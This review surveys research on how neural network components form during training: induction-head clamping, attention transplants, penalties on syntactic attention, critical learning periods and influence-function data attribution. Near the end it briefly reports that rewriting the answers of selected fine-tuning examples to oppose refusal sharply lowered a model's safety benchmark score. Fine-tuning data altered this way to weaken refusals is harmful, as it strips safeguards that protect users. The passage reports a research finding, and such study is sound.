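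| Previous-token layer and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |
| Previous-token layer and matching | Copying | Smooth and exponential |

From these curves, the researchers grouped the five computations into three subcircuits: the previous-token layer (computations 1 and 2); matching, which includes reading the queries and keys (computation 4 and part of 3); and copying, which includes reading the values (computation 5 and the rest of 3). Earlier explanations had concentrated on the first two subcircuits and treated copying as easy.

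The evidence is strongest for copying, since it was learned smoothly by itself and the plateau was longer without it. The evidence is weaker for the previous-token layer because no clamp supplied both matching and copying, so the experiments never isolated that layer's learning curve. A smooth curve also doesn't prove that a subcircuit has no smaller parts, since in the toy model a fourth number that started near 1 would add almost nothing to the plateau. Three is therefore the number of parts that noticeably delayed learning on this task, and it could change with the task or the starting weights.

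### Choosing what to hold fixed

To supply a finished first layer, Singh and colleagues clamped activations. Copying the layer's weights from a trained network and freezing them would have been simpler, but it mixes the effect of having a working first layer with the effect of having one that suits the new second layer. They tried frozen weights from three trained networks with different random seeds, and the new network learned much faster when the weights came from a run with its own seed. All three first layers did the same job, but their outputs lay along different directions in the stream, and the new second layer started out better suited to one set of directions than to the others.

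Activation clamps can also make the task easier than intended. To simulate perfect previous-token heads, the researchers ran the second layer twice. The first run received "A A 0 B A", the shifted sequence those heads would provide, and the researchers kept only its attention patterns. The second run used those patterns but read its values from the original sequence. The network therefore never had to separate information from the two sequences added together in one stream. The copying clamp turned the head's attention scores for the two labels in the sequence directly into logits and effectively ruled out every other label.

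The ordinary network was also less neatly divided than the clamping results suggest. Three of its first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and the other five helped with copying. Ablating those five while preserving the second layer's attention patterns reduced accuracy to 34%. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token greatly slowed learning, perhaps because no head was left to help with copying.

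The most general objection to clamping is that it provides a perfect part from the first step, which the ordinary run never had. To partly address this, the researchers tried weaker clamps. They fixed how one second-layer head split its attention between the labels, for example 70% to the correct label and 30% to the wrong one, and left the other heads free to learn. As they weakened the clamp, the curve changed from exponential to a slower exponential, and finally to the usual plateau and drop when the head attended equally to both labels. So an imperfect head could still speed up learning, and a better head sped it up more.

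Weaker clamps are more realistic, but they still hold the part at one strength, whereas in an ordinary run its strength changes as the rest of the network changes. In the same series, learning was unexpectedly exponential again when the head attended only to the wrong label, because the network copied both labels and subtracted the wrong one. A clamp can therefore cause the remaining parts to learn a solution that ordinary training would rarely find, so both what the clamped network learns and how fast it learns are worth checking.

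### How the data slows each part

Using more characters or more labels delayed the sudden drop in loss. The ordinary loss curve looks similar in both cases, so Singh and colleagues used clamps to find which subcircuit caused each delay. When the network had only matching left to learn, more characters slowed learning but more labels did not. When it had only copying left to learn, the result was the opposite. This makes sense, since more characters require finer comparisons and more labels require the network to output more different answers.

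When the researchers clamped only the previous-token layer, the network learned matching and copying together. Both changes to the data then caused delays, which hid their separate effects.

This experiment identifies which part of a circuit each change in the data slows down. It therefore connects the many studies that find a property of a dataset speeds up or delays an ability with studies that find which parts of a circuit the ability needs. The same approach could help explain why some natural text makes induction heads form faster. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. This is only a guess, because their experiments used far fewer labels than a language model has tokens, and a larger vocabulary also changes the data by packing more text into each token.

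### Why spare heads speed up learning

All eight second-layer heads in the ordinary network became induction heads to some extent. Ablating the strongest, head 3, after training lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and ablating any other one made almost no difference. A researcher who saw only these ablation results might conclude that the other seven heads do nothing.

Accuracy was about 98% both with only head 3 active and with every head except head 3 active. Several weaker heads could also do part of the task alone, including head 2, which reached about 75%. Their contributions add up, so the remaining heads can compensate for the loss of almost any one head. The first layer had similar redundancy. Head 3 could work with any one of the three previous-token heads, and two of those three also provided input to other induction heads.

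To test the heads' role in formation, the researchers disabled all but one second-layer head from the first step of training, and repeated this for each head. Every network still learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the network with eight heads, so the extra heads sped up learning but were not needed for the final ability. Head 3 learned fastest alone and was also the first to form in the full network, but after that the order no longer matched. Head 1 was second to form in the full network but third slowest alone, so the other heads probably affected when it formed.

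One possible explanation is that later heads specialise in the mistakes that earlier ones leave behind. The evidence is mixed. Some later heads accurately copied labels that head 3 copied badly. But head 2 was less accurate than usual on the sequences that head 3 got wrong, which suggests that those sequences were simply harder.

The redundancy may also depend on the task. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes similar ablations in another small transformer with induction heads and contrasts the result with earlier findings that removing one head usually does little harm.

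### Supplying learned attention to a new model

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used a related method on a larger model and a task closer to ordinary language. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. A typical sentence is "James Frida Zhu currently works for Global Dynamics". Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 for training and kept 5 for testing, so a model could not succeed by memorising whole sentences.

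Their standard model had eight layers and 44 million weights. It quickly learned how common each answer was, for example how often each university appeared. Its loss then plateaued at the level achievable from these frequencies alone. The model began to learn facts about particular people only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that attention was causing the delay. To recall an employer, the model has to move information from the name to the position where it predicts the answer. Before it attends to the name, most of the error signal goes to irrelevant words, and the MLP layers that store facts receive little useful feedback. The researchers tested this by giving a new model the attention patterns of an older one:

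1. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints.
2. They restarted training with a second model that had the same initial weights.
3. For each training text, one chosen reference checkpoint computed its attention patterns, and each layer of the second model used these instead of its own.
4. Gradients updated the second model only, so the reference checkpoint never changed.

The experiment has two settings: the training step of the reference checkpoint and the step at which the second model starts using that checkpoint's attention patterns. In the main version, the second model used them from the beginning. If the two steps are the same, the experiment freezes a model's attention partway through its own training.

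The second model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Later patterns from within the plateau generally helped more than earlier ones, so attention must have been improving while the loss stayed flat. The exception was at the very start, where patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to words that identify the attribute, such as "works for", and less to the name. This helps with learning how common each employer is, but it delays learning who works where.

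The experiment shows that good attention is enough to remove the plateau, but not that attention was the only cause of the delay. In the toy model, clamping any one of the three numbers cuts the time to reach 0.5 from 9.1 to 2.3, so a faster run does not identify a unique bottleneck. The attention patterns may also carry information beyond where to look, because the reference model computes them using everything it has learned, including facts about the people.

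A useful control is to fix other parts of the network at their final values. Gopalani and Hu did this in a one-layer transformer that adds neighbouring numbers in a list. When they fixed the embeddings and the attention layer's query and key weights, the rest of the network learned without a significant plateau. Fixing the MLP layer, or the embeddings and output weights, did not help. They could also shorten or lengthen the plateau by multiplying the attention on the correct positions by a number above or below 1, respectively. On this task, the delay therefore came specifically from attention. In an induction circuit, the delay is spread more evenly across the three parts, since supplying copying or the previous-token layer also shortened learning.

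*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bottleneck on two other synthetic tasks. In one, the network had to predict how a row of coloured cells would change from one step to the next. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 training steps, regardless of row length.

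They also tested Pythia models with up to 410 million weights, using saved checkpoints without retraining. For each task, they took the last checkpoint before the model could do it and inserted attention patterns from the next checkpoint. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain in the correct answer's probability. So the rest of the model was nearly ready before attention was, at least within the last thousand steps. The measured effect is probably too large, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt.

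### Uneven data and a shorter plateau

Zucchet and colleagues also shortened the plateau by changing the data. They ranked the people and made the i-th person appear with a probability proportional to i^(−α), so everyone is equally common when α = 0 and a few people dominate when α = 1. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, however many people there were.

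Later in training, uneven data slowed the learning of facts about rare people, because those people appeared less often. The best schedule therefore changed the distribution during training. It trained the model first on only some of the people, which shortened the plateau, and then on everyone equally often. The model ended with more knowledge than it did under any fixed distribution tested.

Their explanation is that the model learns where to attend from the people who appear often in the training data, then uses the same attention for everyone else. This is plausible, but the data experiments did not intervene on attention. A direct test would combine the two methods by giving models good attention patterns from the start and comparing uneven with even training data. If uneven data helps only because the model learns where to attend sooner, its advantage should disappear.

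### Support and complications for the three-part account

Later theoretical work on induction heads identified the same three parts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a simplified two-layer transformer on a similar task, with N pairs of items and labels before the final item. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change this network in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, only three of these changes grew large, and they correspond to the previous-token layer, matching and copying. When the researchers trained only those three, the loss curve was almost the same and the circuit formed slightly sooner.

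They also proved that the parts form in a fixed order:

1. Copying comes first, in a time proportional to N. Even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the right answer, so the output weights can start learning immediately.
2. Matching comes next, in a time proportional to N². Untrained first-layer attention passes on a weak trace of each preceding item, and matching can learn from that.
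3. The previous-token layer comes last, soon after matching, because by then it has a strong signal to learn from.

Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the full circuit take about four times as long to form. Unlike the symmetrical toy model, this analysis accounts for the real parts depending on one another unequally. But the proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that inputs are perfectly distinct, and the simplified network keeps the outputs of different layers separate instead of adding them together. The order may differ in an ordinary transformer.

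Different circuits can also share parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, again used handwritten characters but kept each character's label the same throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the sequence or memorize it. The network first relied on in-context learning, then switched to a hybrid strategy in which it memorized the character's label but still needed that label to appear somewhere in the sequence. During the switch, the second layer hardly changed, while the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

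To test whether the two strategies share parts, the researchers trained a new network on data with random labels, where only in-context learning works, and it stayed on a long plateau. When they clamped the second layer and output weights to those of the network that had switched to the hybrid strategy, the new network learned quickly. In a stricter test, they took these weights from a run in which only the hybrid strategy could work. Weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still let the new network learn in context, but earlier and later weights did not.

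A part that an induction circuit needs can therefore form because it is useful for something else. The original clamping experiments could not show this, because random labels left the network only one strategy. The successes here are more informative than the failures, since these clamps fixed weights, and some may have failed only because those weights did not fit the new first layer.

Singh and colleagues extended the toy model to two products, abc and dbc, which share b and c but compete over whether a or d survives. If abc is faster to learn but slightly worse in the end, it appears first and then fades, as in-context learning did. This suggested that in-context learning would last if it worked as well as its rival. They tested this by making the final image identical to the matching one earlier in the sequence, and in-context learning did persist, including in 12-layer networks. They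 had designed the model to reproduce the rise and fall, so this successful prediction is better evidence for it than the original fit.

Induction circuits can also compete with each other. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, any two layers can form an induction circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that which circuit won depended partly on the starting values of components outside it, perhaps because one competing circuit inhibited another. Leaving only one second-layer head active excludes most of this competition.

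All of these training experiments use synthetic tasks. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) give some evidence that the circuit is not tied to one kind of data. They trained transformers with 2 to 32 layers to match and copy random vectors, and previous-token and induction heads formed as the loss suddenly dropped. They then froze the internal layers of one network and trained only new input and output weights on handwritten characters, which it learned quickly. But both tasks reward little besides matching and copying, whereas ordinary text also rewards many other abilities.

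Holding attention fixed is practical in larger language models, at least for some heads. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) gave 36 heads in models of 124 million weights fixed attention patterns halfway through training. Letting those patterns keep learning instead improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01% and made each update about 12% slower. But the study had picked heads whose patterns a fixed average could closely approximate. An induction head has to attend to different positions in different texts, so a single fixed pattern cannot replace it. Clamping one in a language model would require computing patterns separately for each text, as in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, and running a second model alongside the first throughout training.

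## Suppressing or encouraging a structure for part of training

A researcher can clamp an attention head only if they know what the head should do on every training example, and for many structures nobody knows this. A looser method is to add a loss term that penalises or rewards the structure whenever it appears. This term can cover every head at once, and the researcher can switch it on or off at any step.

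### Forked runs

To find out when a structure matters, a researcher can fork a training run:

1. Save a checkpoint, including the optimiser's state.
2. Continue training from it several times, changing one factor in each copy, such as a penalty that stays on for 5,000 steps.
3. Leave one copy unchanged as a control.
4. Compare the resulting networks.

The start and length of the change determine what the experiment tests. If suppressing a structure for the first tenth of training lowers final accuracy, but suppressing it from then on does not, the structure helped early learning and the finished network can do without it. If only the later suppression lowers accuracy, the finished network relies on the structure but can build it late. If both lower accuracy, the structure matters throughout. A run also has less time to recover when suppression ends later, so researchers should compare runs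 after equal total training and again after equal training since suppression ended.

Each version needs several random seeds, because a single penalised run may lack an ability by chance. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated string, with ten runs at each size. All ten runs learned to do this at both 160 and 410 million weights, though at different times, but some runs at smaller sizes never did.

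Forks with equal scores can also differ internally. One check is to measure the loss along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. A rise in the middle suggests different mechanisms, but Barez and colleagues warn that a flat loss does not prove the mechanisms are the same.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) used a simple version of this design in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, starting every change at step 0. They trained BERT models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Some attention heads in such models come to specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "ugly" to the noun it describes, and another may link "nests" to its verb. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

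They measured it against a standard grammatical analysis, in which almost every word has one parent, the word it depends on. The parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". The measure, the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), takes three steps:

1. For each word, each head picks the other word with which it has the largest attention weight, in either direction.
2. For each type of relation, the researchers keep the head that picks the correct parent most often.
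3. UAS is the share of words whose parent these selected heads pick correctly.

They tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. For example, a model should give "These patients do respect themselves" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "himself". Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In ordinary training, the loss fell steeply from about step 20,000 to step 30,000, and UAS jumped at the start of this fall. UAS then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy rose abruptly soon afterwards. The order was the same in all three runs, and both jumps remained when the researchers replaced the accuracy scores with continuous measures.

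To control the structure, they changed the loss to

loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of γ(i, j) over all grammatically linked words i and j

γ(i, j) = largest attention weight from i to j in any head + largest weight from j to i in any head

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. γ uses the largest weight in any head, so the penalty still applies if the structure forms in a different head.

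### Permanent suppression, promotion and a short delay

The table gives averages over three runs, after 100,000 steps and then after 300,000. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77, then 1.55 | 74%, then 75% | 0.74, then 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 67%, then 62% | 0.69, then 0.73 |
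| Promoted throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 74%, then 77% | 0.59, then 0.63 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 75%, then 76% | 0.74, then 0.75 |

Permanent suppression prevented the abrupt rise in grammatical ability, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain because the figures for ordinary and suppressed models at 300,000 steps both have standard errors of 5 points. The suppressed models stayed above 50%, so some grammatical ability develops without the structure. The penalty was still on at the end of training, so the gap does not come only from what the models failed to learn.

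Promoting syntactic attention lowered the loss early on but made it much worse later. More syntactic attention is therefore not better in general, even though the model's grammar did not get worse.

The most surprising result came from temporary suppression. Under permanent suppression, the loss began an early drop at about step 6,000, well before syntactic attention normally forms. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that relies more on distant words. As evidence, they found that the suppressed models first improved at filling gaps in long passages, and that their attention depended less on distance. The effect of temporary suppression depended on whether it ended before, during or after this drop:

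- When the penalty ended at step 3,000, syntactic attention formed sooner and its jump was larger.
- When it ended during the drop, the models were worse on every measure than with any other release time.
- When it ended well after the drop, UAS never jumped and the loss stayed higher than in ordinary training, but the damage was smaller than for a release during the drop.

The pattern was similar when the researchers tested every model 50,000 steps after its release, so unequal recovery time is not its only cause.

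Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with other useful learning and that delaying it briefly helps the model, but the evidence for a benefit is modest. The loss improved by only 0.02 at 100,000 steps, and choosing the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest loss at that point exaggerates its advantage. By 300,000 steps the difference had disappeared, so a short delay seems to speed up training without producing a better final model. The harm from releasing the penalty around step 6,000 may also depend on the training schedule, because the learning rate, which scales each weight update, was still rising until step 10,000.

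### What normal checkpoints would have suggested

In an ordinary run, syntactic attention forms just before grammatical ability improves, which suggests that one leads to the other. But across 25 finished BERT models, each trained separately, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or loss, which suggests the opposite. Both observations are compatible with the suppression results if a model needs a certain amount of the structure and gains nothing from more. Neither would have suggested that a short delay could help, because no ordinary run includes one.

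Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, extended the experiment to two-layer GPT-2 models, which predict each token using only the preceding text. They applied the penalty throughout training, at two strengths. Grammar scores were lower than the ordinary model's, and lowest with the stronger penalty. This result supports the link between syntactic attention and grammar in a second kind of model, but the experiment did not test the benefit of a short delay.

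Their main question was why language models become worse at predicting human reading times partway through training, even as they get better at predicting text. The decline starts at about the time specialised heads form. Ablating single heads at five checkpoints did not explain the decline, since no correlation between a head's specialisation and the effect of ablating it remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Suppressing syntactic attention during training reduced the decline in most cases. The heads may therefore have changed what the models learned next without directly causing the poor predictions, though the decline did not disappear completely.

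### Starting a penalty later

Chen and colleagues varied only when suppression ended. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, also varied when it began. They studied class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class, in an image classifier called ResNet-50. For each neuron, they computed

selectivity = (response to its preferred class − average response to the others) / (sum of the two)

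In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell over the next few. The researchers then penalised selectivity in those layers.

| Penalty | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, kept on | Much lower, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From any of epochs 1 to 5, kept on | Close to ordinary training |
| First four epochs only | Recovered by epoch 20 |

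Together, the three rows show that the network needed some time without the penalty, but that time could come after the first epoch. The first two rows alone would leave open the possibility that the first epoch was essential. Promoting selectivity early in training also lowered accuracy, so more selectivity was not always better.

### Degrading the data for part of training

Researchers used the same timing design on training data before they applied it to components. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, took the idea from animals, in which poor vision during a short period of infancy can cause permanent damage. They trained networks to classify small images, blurring the images at first and then training for 160 more epochs on clear ones, however long the blur lasted. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was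 up to three times as high as without it. In a second test, they varied when a 40-epoch period of blur began. It did the most harm when it began at about epoch 30, and little or none later in training.

The type of damage to the data mattered too. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the images with noise did less harm than blurring them, probably because a network trained on blurred images learns to rely on coarse shapes, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

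Part of the harm comes from the training schedule. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect with a learning rate that shrank by 3% per epoch, so after 60 epochs of blur the rate had fallen to 16% of its original value. Resetting it when training switched to clear images almost closed the gap. But the schedule can't explain all of the harm, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate.

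Pawlak's explanation fits the BERT experiment less well. Chen and colleagues' learning rate had fallen by no more than about a tenth by step 100,000, yet models released from the penalty after the early drop still did not develop the usual syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether to call this a critical period. They describe the early drop as the end of one, but elsewhere they reject the term because, they say, models learn the suppressed behaviour as soon as the penalty ends, which their late-release runs contradict.

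Changing the data has the advantage of leaving the network's loss function the same, but blur affects everything a network could learn from fine detail, so the experiment can't identify which missing structure caused the harm. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) narrows this down with a network that receives two equally informative images through separate pathways. After a period of blur in one pathway, the network never learned to combine the two images as well as it otherwise would have. This shows that the problem is in how the network combines its inputs, but not which component is responsible. Acting on a component can test a specific explanation, provided the penalty changes little else.

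### Side effects of a penalty

A penalty changes the gradients for every weight that influences the penalised structure, so it can disturb training in ways unrelated to that structure. The timing of an effect does little to rule this out, because networks are more sensitive to many kinds of intervention early in training. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) found that weight decay, which targets no particular structure, improved final performance as much when applied only in the first epochs as when applied throughout, and had little effect when applied only late.

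Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected something closely associated with syntactic attention instead of the structure itself. But they note that the penalty targets syntax specifically, and that when they shifted the timing of the structure, grammatical ability still appeared after it. Their results also count against general damage to the models as the explanation, because the promoted models had by far the highest loss but were as good at grammar as ordinary models, while the suppressed models were worse at grammar despite having a lower loss than the promoted ones.

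These comparisons don't separate the effect of grammatical links from the effect of proximity. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. The suppressed models did attend less to nearby words, which might have harmed their grammar even if syntactic links as such were unimportant. A good control would penalise attention between words that are equally far apart but have no grammatical link. If that penalty didn't harm the models' grammar, the case for syntactic attention would be much stronger.

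Measuring other behaviours can also reveal side effects. Ranadive and colleagues found that both suppressing and promoting selectivity made the network predict a few classes too often during the first epochs. Aoyama and Wilcox penalised the attention pattern of induction heads. When these heads would normally form, the penalised models briefly became worse at predicting words later in a text than words near its beginning, so the penalty did more than stop them from improving.

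A penalised structure may also survive in another form. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalised concepts inside image and language models and found that a concept could move to a different direction that the original detector missed. Detectors retrained after the penalty recovered the concept in most settings. A BERT model could similarly reduce Chen and colleagues' penalty by spreading its attention to linked words over many heads, since the penalty depends only on the largest weight. The model could then have a low UAS but still contain syntactic information. Researchers could check for this by training a new classifier to identify each word's parent from the suppressed model's activations.

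## Tracing a mechanism back to training examples

A penalty during training can show what a structure contributes to the finished network, but not which text made the structure form. The direct way to find that out is counterfactual retraining, which means repeating the run without certain examples. Doing this one example at a time is impossible. A Pythia model trains on about a million sequences of text every thousand steps, so testing each of them would take a million runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of every example first, and retrain only to test the estimates:

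1. Define a score S for the component, such as how much an induction head raises the logit of the token it should copy.
2. Estimate how much each training example raises or lowers S.
3. Remove or repeat the examples with the highest estimates, and retrain.
4. Do the same with an equal number of random examples, and compare S across the runs.

The random examples are essential because removing any 100,000 sequences leaves the model with less training, and repeating any 100,000 gives it more.

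### The influence formula

The usual tool for the second step is an influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. It estimates what would happen if training gave one example, z, slightly more weight:

influence of z on S = −∇S · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in weight space that raises this loss fastest. Training on z pushes the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
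- H is the Hessian, which describes how the average training loss curves in every direction. It captures how strongly the rest of the data resists a change. If the loss curves ten times as steeply in one direction as in another, the same push moves the weights a tenth as far, so the formula multiplies by the inverse, H⁻¹.
- ∇S converts the estimated movement of the weights into a change in the score.

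A positive result predicts that more weight on z would raise S.

A model with a single weight, w, is trained to match ten numbers whose mean is 5. If the loss on a number y is ½(w − y)², training ends at w = 5 and H is 1. For the example y = 9, the gradient is 5 − 9 = −4, so if S is w, the influence is +4. Each example has a weight of one tenth in the average loss, so the formula predicts that removing this one will lower w by 0.4. Retraining on the other nine numbers gives 41/9, or about 4.56, a fall of 0.44. The estimate is close, but it gets worse as more examples are removed, because the formula describes only very small changes.

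In a network with 14 million weights, H has about 200 trillion entries, so nobody can compute its inverse exactly. Researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature separately from two much smaller matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs.

### Scoring a single attention head

Most influence studies estimate how training examples affect a model's loss on some test text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replaced that loss with a score for one component. They also computed the gradients and the curvature using only that component's own weights, C:

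influence of z on C = −∇S · H⁻¹ ∇L(z), with every term restricted to the weights in C

For a previous-token head, S is the average attention from each token to the one before it in random sequences, and C contains the head's query and key weights. For an induction head, S is how much the head's output adds to the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences, and C contains all of the head's weights. Examples selected by scoring only where the induction head attends had a weaker effect, so it helped to score what the head copies as well.

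They ran the experiments on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They trained these again with the original settings and data order, saving checkpoints more often, and scored every sequence in the period when the head forms. These are the settings for induction heads:

| Model | Steps scored | Sequences scored | Sequences repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000 to 1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
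| 31M | 0 to 1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70M | 0 to 999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160M | 0 to 799 | 819,200 | 100,000 |

Chen, Luo and Pan give an upper limit for these edits of 10% of the sequences in the scored period of training. The repeated set for the 160M model was slightly over the limit, at 12%, and the deleted set, at 80,000 sequences, was just under it. A full Pythia run uses about 146 million sequences, so the selected ones are less than 0.1% of the run.

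The researchers deleted a sequence by cancelling its gradient and leaving the rest of the run unchanged. They repeated sequences by inserting extra copies at a chosen step, such as step 900 in the 14M model. Deleting sequences delayed or weakened the target head, and repeating them made it form sooner. This held for all four model sizes and both types of head. Editing the same number of random sequences made almost no difference. The edits for induction heads also shifted the models' in-context learning in the same direction.

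The researchers judged these results mainly by where the heads attended, which does not prove that the heads affected predictions. To check this, they ablated the target head in the 14M runs on sequences where the model had to complete a repeated pattern. Ranking the runs by how much the ablation lowered the correct token's logit gave the same order as ranking them by attention score.

### Repetitive text

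The highest-ranked sequences were extremely repetitive. They included XML files full of nearly identical encoded strings, LaTeX, program code, database rows, and meaningless text such as "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense because an induction head lowers the loss most on text that repeats itself.

It also raises the possibility that the influence calculation is just a compute-heavy way to search for repetition. To test this, Chen, Luo and Pan built a comparison set with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases as the high-influence sequences, and with similar entropy and sources. Adding this set to the training data had a smaller effect than adding the high-influence sequences, so the ranking picks up something beyond short repeated phrases, though the comparison doesn't show what.

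The examples chosen for one head also affected other heads. In the 14M model, the top sequences for three induction heads overlapped heavily with one another, and much less with those for three other heads. Deleting or repeating the sequences chosen for one induction head changed the other induction heads too. In the 160M model, some heads weakened while others grew stronger. A researcher who measured only the target head in that model could conclude that the mechanism had been lost when other heads had taken over the target head's function.

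If the structure of the text is what matters, artificial text with the same structure should work as well. The team gave the top 2,000 sequences from the 14M model to a large language model, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. They added this text to the training data of all four models shortly before or during the period when induction heads form.

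| Model | Sequences added | Induction score without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The gains are modest, between 10% and 16%, and are reported without error ranges, but they all go in the same direction. The 160M model's own templates raised its score only to 0.521, less than templates from the 14M model did. A small model may therefore be enough to find useful data for a larger one. In the 14M model, artificial text outperformed the natural sequences in amounts of up to 50,000, but natural text did better at 100,000, perhaps because the templates could not produce enough variety.

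### Timing more than existence

The runs with deletions and the runs with repetitions eventually reached similar induction scores, so the models trained without the selected sequences still formed induction heads, only later. This supports a weaker claim than the one Chen, Luo and Pan draw from the deletions, which is that the selected examples are necessary for the circuit to develop. They accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they attribute the final formation of the heads to the training data as a whole.

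They also found that the sudden rise in the induction score did not depend on special text arriving at that moment. High-influence sequences were spread evenly over the period they studied. In the 14M model, they replaced the high-influence sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-influence sequences from earlier or later in training. Replacements from all three periods they tried worked better than random ones.

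In a more drastic test, they masked a random 95% of the sequences, and the induction score still rose. The remaining 5% of a Pythia batch is about 51 sequences per step, with the same mixture of text, so the average gradient points in roughly the same direction. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that the heads hardly depend on the data. It shows that the score can rise with much less text, but not that it can rise without repetitive text.

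Together, the experiments show that the selected examples affect when induction heads form much more than whether they form. The training data contain so many other repeated passages that the heads can form without any one group of this size.

The method also misses some ways data can matter. Text that strengthens only the previous-token head would help the induction circuit, but it could score near zero for the induction head because the formula includes only the induction head's own weights. Chen, Luo and Pan considered adding up influence along the whole path but decided against it because the total would mix a training example's direct effect on the earlier head with effects that reach it through the later one.

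### When influence scores fail

Other retraining experiments give reasons for caution about influence scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studied how a language model with 67 million weights learns grammar, and checked its influence scores by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. It warns that the scores do not predict the size of the effect of retraining. Influence functions approximate how a trained network would respond to a small change while staying close to its current weights and predictions, which can differ from how a new network would turn out if trained without the example. They can also miss redundancy, where removing any one sentence has no measurable effect but removing the whole group does.

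High influence also does not guarantee that an example contains the feature or fact being studied. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three approximations of influence by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. For both grammar and factual knowledge, high-influence examples were relevant on average, but some did not contain the grammatical feature or the fact itself.

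The most serious negative result comes from fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, aiming to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples.

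In a further test on refusing harmful requests, some effects were the opposite of what was predicted. A 7B model scored 0.841 on one safety benchmark after ordinary fine-tuning. Doubling the weight of examples that should have helped lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those that should have hurt raised it to 0.863. The influence scores were still useful for finding examples where changing the answer had a large effect, even though changing the weight did not. When the researchers kept the selected prompts and rewrote their answers to oppose refusal, the score fell to 0.416 for the examples that should have helped, compared with 0.631 for random ones.

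All three researchers who ran the induction-head experiments also worked on this study, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain the different outcomes. The induction experiments had a much narrower target and took place while the head was forming. A tendency to refuse probably depends on many components that exist before fine-tuning starts. A ranking alone is not evidence of cause, so each new target needs its own retraining with random controls. Chen, Luo and Pan also ranked examples for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but did not test those rankings by retraining the models.

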